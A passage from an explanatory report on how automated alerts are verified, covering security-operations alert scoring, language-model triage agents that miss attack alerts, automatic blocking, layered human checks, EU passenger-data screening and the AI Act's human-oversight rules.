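An alert's weight depends on its score and on how often its rule fires. An alert with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times a day. Two alerts, each with a weight of 0.5, raise an account's risk to 0.75, just over the 0.7 threshold for notifying an analyst. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens.

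Suppression uses a list of exceptions. The software learns which rules keep firing on the harmless activity of particular users or machines, and silences those combinations. The simulation measured each method at its normal setting and then with a limit of ten false positives a day:

| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures alone | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
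| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 69% | 0% |
| Correlation rules with suppression | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Grouping and ranking by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Grouping, ranking and suppression | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk spreading between linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures detect the most attacks, but only if the team can read thousands of false alarms a day. Suppression removed nearly 99% of the correlation rules' false positives and lowered the share of attacks they detected by 9 percentage points. That is an excellent tradeoff if future attacks resemble past ones, but the tuned rules lost two-thirds of their sensitivity on new types of attack.

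Exceptions also tend to accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). An exception records that something is harmless, and like the record of the Minab school, it can become wrong without anyone changing it. If someone silenced a detector's alerts for a backup server years ago, that detector may do little to expose an intruder who takes over the server now. Giving every exception an expiry date would help, though teams would have to repeat some work.

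The risk formula also treats alerts as independent evidence, a weakness it shares with the risk scores for ships. An engineer repairing a failed system at night could easily set off several alerts that all have the same innocent cause.

Canale's positive results are best cases, as the paper acknowledges, because the simulated company logs everything and can link every record to a person or machine. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the activity of hired attackers within the false-positive limit only once. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the limit stayed at ten false positives a day, the share of attacks found fell by half.

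### Language models that close alerts

Many teams hope a language model can do the first analyst's job. In Canale's simulation, a model removed about 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also removed every alert for 31 to 44% of the attacks.

As with a filter for cargo images, the value of a model that closes alerts automatically depends on how many alerts analysts could read without it. Suppose a queue holds 990 false alerts and 10 true ones, and the model closes 90% of the false alerts and 40% of the true ones. Analysts then have 105 alerts, 6 of them true. If they could read only 100 of the original 1,000, chosen at random, they would see one true alert on average, so the model helps a great deal. If they could read all 1,000 carefully, using the model would make them miss four attacks.

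Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied how models end up closing true alerts. They replayed four days of logs and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack, and let the agents search the logs before deciding. Across five common ways of organising their reasoning, the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

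Agents wrongly closed attack alerts partly because they treated an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. When their searches found no related activity, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search can also find nothing because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking an agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct decisions wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The reviewing agent mostly reinterpreted evidence it already had, so its errors were correlated with the first decision.

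The researchers then built a system with three agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it from a separate context, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. *CORTEX* also reports that several cooperating agents produced fewer false positives than one.

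The low miss rate is less impressive than it looks because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. A one-line instruction to pass on every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives. The agents didn't have this information, so their mistakes are still useful to study, but the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks.

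Attacks were also unusually common in the test, at 18% of alerts. Based on the published figures, the new system sent analysts about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, if only 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8% of the alerts sent to analysts would come from attacks.

Models score better on other tests, but those tests contain few attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 alerts from a set of 100, of which half were true. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each missed one of the five true ones. With only five true alerts, each model's long-run miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

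A safer design limits which alerts the model may close. In Canale's full system, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes straight to an analyst, and the model may close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the system kept 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. The model closed none of the 25 attacks that reached it, although a true loss rate of about 11% could produce that result by chance. It closed four attacks in three new simulated companies. The whole pipeline found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune the system.

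### More attacks and the same false alarms

Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, which raises the base rate. A large enough rise can improve a detector's precision, though Axelsson doubted that this would ever help much, since attacks would have to grow far faster than the logs. If the small office had 20 intrusions a day instead of two, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of 17% instead of 2%. About one alert in six would be real, which ought to keep analysts more attentive.

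If real intrusions increased, a security team's workload would grow much faster than its alert queue. Suppose a false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss and a real intrusion takes eight hours to deal with. With 100 false alarms and two intrusions a day, the team has about 33 hours of daily work. With 20 intrusions, the number of alerts rises only from 102 to 120, but the work rises to about 177 hours. A team that planned its staffing by counting alerts would have far too few people.

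The effect depends on whether the extra attacks succeed. Many automated attacks fail because the target has already fixed the weakness they exploit. The resulting alerts are correct but need little action, so they lengthen the queue without adding many incidents. Companies' own AI agents may also set off more benign triggers, since they read many files and run at odd hours.

A filter also misses more attacks when the base rate is higher. A model that closes 40% of true alerts would miss less than one attack a day when there are two, and eight a day when there are 20. Teams that chose their suppression rules and triage settings in a year with fewer attacks should probably lower their thresholds, although this adds alerts when they have the least time to read them.

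### Blocking without asking

Software can also act on an alert by itself. FireEye's detector could delete malware automatically, which might have stopped the theft at Target, but Target's security team had turned that function off. The two experts in the Inquirer article said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes flagged harmless data and halted email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business.

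This fear was reasonable. Target's attackers had disguised their program as a product from BMC Software, whose tools large companies use to manage their computers. A detector that can't tell the two apart might delete the real one. Target also had to decide before the holiday shopping season, when an hour of broken tills would cost the most.

The decision rule from the first section suggests setting a separate probability threshold for each action. Suppose that leaving an intruder alone causes 100 units of harm. If wrongly locking one employee's account for half an hour causes 0.5 units, the lock is justified when the probability of an intrusion is above about 0.5%. If wrongly disconnecting the server that runs a shop's tills causes 300 units, the threshold is 75%. An alert with a precision of 2% would justify the lock but not the disconnection.

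The harm from false positives can grow faster than their number. In Axelsson's small office, software with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would lock out each of the two dozen users about four times a day. They would soon share passwords or demand exemptions, and each exemption would give intruders another way in. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the software would lock out one person a day, which an office could probably tolerate.

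Acting on every signal is too costly, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies between these extremes, which set how long to wait before responding to a signal. Waiting lets the software collect more evidence, but it also gives a real intruder more time. Target could have waited a day and still stopped the theft, whereas an automated attack may be over in minutes.

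For a suspicious sign-in, the software can avoid much of this trade-off by asking the user for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A legitimate user loses a few seconds, and an intruder with only a stolen password can't continue. There is no similarly quick test for a suspicious program on a server.

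## How verification differs across the cases and what it achieves

Most of the other cases have no check as quick and easy as a code from a phone. The table compares all nine, with school cameras and street microphones in separate rows. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public figure.

| Case | Base rate | Who receives the alert | Time available | Further evidence | Who can stop the action | Can it be undone? | Are outcomes on record? |
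| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False cargo report | Unknown | Officers across the military | Probably hours or more | The intelligence on the manifest | Commanders | A boarding only partly | Not publicly |
| Ship detection | Unknown for smuggling | Analysts | Hours to days | Other images, port records | Analysts | Yes, until someone acts on it | Mostly in tests |
| Suspected drug boats | Unknown | Patrols and commanders | Minutes to hours | Radio call, overflight, search | Commanders | A boarding mostly, a strike never | For boardings, with gaps |
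| Cargo containers | No terrorist weapon found by 2012 | Customs officers | Days | X-ray image, isotope reading, search | Customs officers | Mostly, at the cost of delay | Yes, with gaps |
| School at Minab | Unknown | Targeting staff | Years before the war | New images, the school's website | Commanders | No | Report unreleased |
| Air defence | About 1 missile per 4,000 friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 | Missile or ship crews | One to several minutes | IFF, flight path, other radars | The crew's commander | No | After most shootdowns, but rarely for near misses |
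| School gun cameras | Unknown, very low | Company reviewers, school staff, police | Seconds to minutes | The video, people at the scene | School safety staff, police | Partly | Partly |
| Gunshot sensors | Unknown | Company reviewers, police | Minutes | Emergency calls, casings | Police | Mostly | Yes, but many causes stay unknown |
| Computer security | 1 successful attack per 10 million alerts at one centre | Analysts | Minutes to days | Other logs, the user | Analysts or their customer | A locked account yes, stolen data no | Missed attacks mostly unknown |

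The time available explains only part of the difference in verification. Officers had plenty of time to check the cargo report, and targeting staff had years to check the Minab record. Customs officers have days, but they must resolve a high-risk score before they release the shipment. Nobody is known to have had a similar duty to recheck the cargo report or the Minab record.

The most destructive actions tend to leave the poorest records. Customs officers and police log many thousands of alerts that turned out to be harmless, while strikes on boats destroy the evidence. Air defence is a partial exception, because militaries usually investigate when they shoot down the wrong aircraft.

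### What a second check adds

The vessel detector in the first section screened 10,000 ships, 10 of which were smuggling. It raised 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Suppose that a second check passes 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 8.1 true alerts and 5 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to 62%:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.9}{9 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.05} = \frac{8.1}{13.1} \approx 62\%$$

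Now suppose the second check is an analyst looking at the same satellite image, who passes 50% of the false alerts because the shapes that misled the detector also mislead the analyst. There are still 8.1 true alerts, but 50 false ones, so precision is 14%. Both versions of the check lose 0.9 of the 9 smugglers the detector had found.

A third check can help a lot or do slight harm. The last row of the next table covers a hypothetical case in which about 47 of the 100 false alerts would fool anyone who looked at the image, and reviewers judge the rest independently.

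| Checks after the detector | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Smugglers missed, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| One independent check | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 1.9 |
| One check of the same image | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Two independent checks | 7.3 | 0.2 | 97% | 2.7 |
| Two checks of the same image | 7.3 | 47 | 13% | 2.7 |

The second reviewer of the same image removes only about 3 more false alerts and misses another 0.8 smugglers, so precision falls slightly. Adding reviewers, a natural response to a scandal, achieves little if they all look at the same evidence.

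Under the invented costs used earlier, boarding was justified only if the alert had at least a 33% probability of being correct. To reach that, a check would have to stop about 84% of the false alerts. The independent check stops well over that share, but the correlated check stops far fewer. The main danger is that a commander will assume the correlated check is independent and board believing the probability is 62% when it is 14%.

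Testing a check on ordinary honest ships can understate its error rate in operation. The check may wrongly confirm only 5% of those ships as threats, but half of the honest ships that the detector has already flagged. In operation the check is applied only to flagged ships, so testers need to use the detector's own false alarms.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports checking alerts against an independent source. Emergency calls helped separate real gunfire from false alerts in Durham, and satellite images exposed the false warship tracks. The main drawback is delay, but the second source can also be unreliable, as ships' own broadcasts were in the jammed waters off Iran.

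Decent evidence also supports staged responses, in which each step is more forceful than the last and officers reassess between steps. The US Coast Guard found mistaken suspicions by boarding boats, without using lethal force, though those boats and the intelligence about them may differ from those in the air strikes. One drawback of staging is that a smuggler who sees a patrol coming has time to throw the cargo overboard.

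The case for showing provenance and uncertainty is more indirect. It rests mainly on the unlabelled cargo report and on McGuirl and Sarter's test of pilots who could see an aid's confidence. Labels are easy to add, but they don't correct errors by themselves. Readers might also discount every report that mentions AI, including the correct ones.

Dates on target records would have given the planners of the Minab strike a reason to check again, though nobody has published a test of how much such dates help. The workload seems manageable. If a database holds 10,000 sites and each recheck takes an hour, checking every site once every two years would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. But dates only help if targets with old records are suspended until someone confirms them, and that will delay action against some real threats.

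The argument for cancellations that reach everyone rests largely on the arrest at Kenwood High School. One incident is usually weak evidence, but here the fault is clear and easy to fix. A dispatcher who can see that an alert is cancelled won't send a car because of an old screenshot. The risk is that a wrong cancellation would stop everyone from responding, including a person who had correctly seen a gun.

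Giving people the authority to stop an action has a mixed record. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, and Petrov reported a false alarm instead of an attack. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but it made no difference. Target's staff had the authority to dismiss alerts and dismissed a real one. Authority probably helps most when the person who has it can also see evidence that was not in the alert.

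Random audits can reveal missed threats, as in the container example, but their usefulness depends on which cases people audit. In the vessel example, the detector leaves 1 smuggler among roughly 9,900 ships it didn't flag, so boarding 500 of those at random would almost certainly find nothing. The independent check rejects about 96 alerts, which contain 0.9 smugglers on average, so a random boarding among them is about 90 times as likely to find a smuggler. Auditing rejected alerts would be a practical way to test the reviewers, though it wouldn't show what the detector had missed.

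Published error counts let outsiders see problems that an agency may prefer to ignore. US customs revised how it tests its risk rules after auditors reported that it hadn't measured the rules' accuracy. The agency might have acted anyway, so the evidence that the report prompted the change is circumstantial. Publishing only false alarm counts could backfire, because an agency can lower the count by raising its alert threshold and missing more threats.

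### Threats that leave no time

Many people who build or operate fast systems think this emphasis on review is misguided. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted only seconds, and an automated intruder can copy a company's files while an analyst is still reading the alert. In their view, a careful review protects nobody if it ends after the missile lands, so designers should accept more false alarms to act in time.

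In the vessel example, the independent check spares 95 honest ships a wrongful action but loses 0.9 of the 9 detected threats. If the check is free, skipping it makes sense only when a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a wrongful action. If half of the real threats would do their damage during the check, it loses about 5 of the 9, and the threshold falls to about 19 times. A miss could easily be that much worse than a wrongful action when a missile is heading towards a crowded ship.

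This is a good argument in the cases of air defence, school shootings and some computer attacks. It doesn't apply to the cargo report, containers or Minab, and it is weaker when the first action is mild, such as a temporary account lock.

Even for fast threats, people can do much of the verification beforehand, as the reviews of the Patriot shootdowns recommended. This also carries a risk, because narrower criteria for identifying missiles can miss a weapon nobody expected. But a crew with one minute to decide will use that time better if the equipment is known to work.

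### Air passenger data and the duty to review

European law requires people to check automated alerts about airline passengers. Airlines send passenger name records, the details in a booking, to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software compares the records with lists of wanted people and objects and, according to the European Commission (2020), with patterns such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

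In case C-817/19, brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) considered whether this violates the rights to privacy and data protection. It noted that on individual review, at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved to be incorrect matches. The Commission's percentages fit this only roughly:

| Year | Passengers flagged | Passed on after review | Flagged but not passed on |
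| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% of matches |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% of matches |

Five out of six is 83%, so the Court's figure looks slightly too high for 2019.

The Court upheld the system but interpreted the law narrowly. It accepted that errors limit the system's suitability, and held that this suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". The units must review every match individually by non-automated means, using clear and objective criteria, and keep records of the review. They may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Police and border authorities can't base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone, and must prefer the reviewer's conclusion where it differs from the automated result.

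The ruling also requires the software's patterns to include facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt, and the units must update these patterns regularly to reduce false positives. The Court ruled out machine learning that changes its own criteria without human review, partly because a reviewer might be unable to find out why such a program had flagged somebody. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court.

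Critics thought the Court was too lenient. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the error rate alone should have shown the analysis to be unsuitable. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula write in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) that the Court set no limit on false positives and never addressed the base rate. They doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can review them meaningfully. They also warn of "selective adherence", in which reviewers accept the computer's suggestion more readily when it matches their own prejudices.

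The error rate alone isn't decisive, because a match that an official quickly dismisses does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, though it is still an intrusion. A better test is the share of matches surviving review that are wrong, but the Court had no figure for that. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, also objected to the evidence of benefit, because the Commission had offered a small number of success stories for a system that processes data on a mass scale.

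Germany has published more. The government's answer in the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives these figures for 2024:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers repeatedly | 153.7 million |
| Cases from matches with databases | 207,409 |
| Cases from matches with patterns | 6,831 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 |
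| Measures against a person whom officers found and identified | 10,426 |
| Arrests, included in those measures | 1,525 |

The system's precision depends on what counts as correct. Reviewers referred 42% of the cases onward, but only about 5% of all cases led to a measure against a person and 0.7% to an arrest. The last two figures understate precision, because most referrals concerned objects such as stolen documents, and the government hasn't evaluated what happened in those 67,059 referrals. If the two counts use the same unit, about 23,000 referrals concerned people, and officers found the right person and acted in about 45% of them. In some of the others, the person may have missed the flight.

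These figures suggest that the reviewers aren't simply approving what the software gives them. The workload also looks manageable. If all 93 staff at the police unit reviewed cases, each would handle about ten per working day, far fewer than in a computer security team's queue. According to an earlier Bundestag paper, reviewers passed on 87,845 of 441,608 matches in 2022, or 20%. The rise to 42% by 2024 may reflect better matching, but the newer figures count repeated matches for one journey as a single case, which could explain part of the rise.

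A high rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers reject the right cases. No published audit shows how many wanted people were among the roughly 124,000 cases that German reviewers dismissed in 2024. Reviewers can check name matches more easily than pattern matches. When a passenger shares a wanted person's name, details from an identity document, a partly independent source, may settle the matter. When a pattern flags a passenger for an expensive detour, no document can show that the detour was innocent. The government doesn't report the results of pattern matches separately, so outsiders can't tell whether review works as well for them.

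The patterns can also go out of date, as the record at Minab did. Germany had 83 patterns in use in October 2025, and the oldest had been running for nearly four years. The government publishes their start dates, which is more than most agencies do, but its answer doesn't include the date of each pattern's last review.

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act takes a more general approach. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the Act's rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The Act also explicitly requires providers to enable the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias.

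The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such software, so national lawmakers could remove much of the rule's effect.

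As of December 2026, no part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Annex III uses include biometrics, law enforcement and migration. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

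Before lawmakers adopted the delay, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted critics who called the exemption for older systems a loophole. The exemption matters more for private companies than for police forces, because companies could keep an old system outside the Act indefinitely. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a case like Minab or the cargo report even in Europe.

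How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both reviewers confirm only about 10. If 50 of the matches show people so alike that anyone comparing the photographs would confirm them, and the reviewers make independent errors on 10% of the rest, both confirm about 60. Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match also rejects more true matches. If each independently recognises 90% of true matches, the requirement loses 19% of them, compared with 10% for a single reviewer.

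The law's requirement that reviewers check a match "separately" should help, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved it may look less carefully. But one of the Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers, and the operator has already seen the software's answer. The Act also doesn't require either reviewer to consult anything besides the two images, such as a travel record showing that the suspect was in another country.

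There is little direct evidence that Article 14 will work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily check requirements such as effective human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but not that a tired officer would reject a plausible false match. Awareness may also be a weak safeguard, and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that a short course could even make things worse.

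A police force could measure how often its reviewers confirm false matches by planting some, much as airports test their screeners. If reviewers confirmed 10 out of 200, their true error rate would probably be between 2% and 9%. The false matches should come from the software's own past mistakes, since random strangers would be too easy to reject. The force would also have to plant some true matches, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
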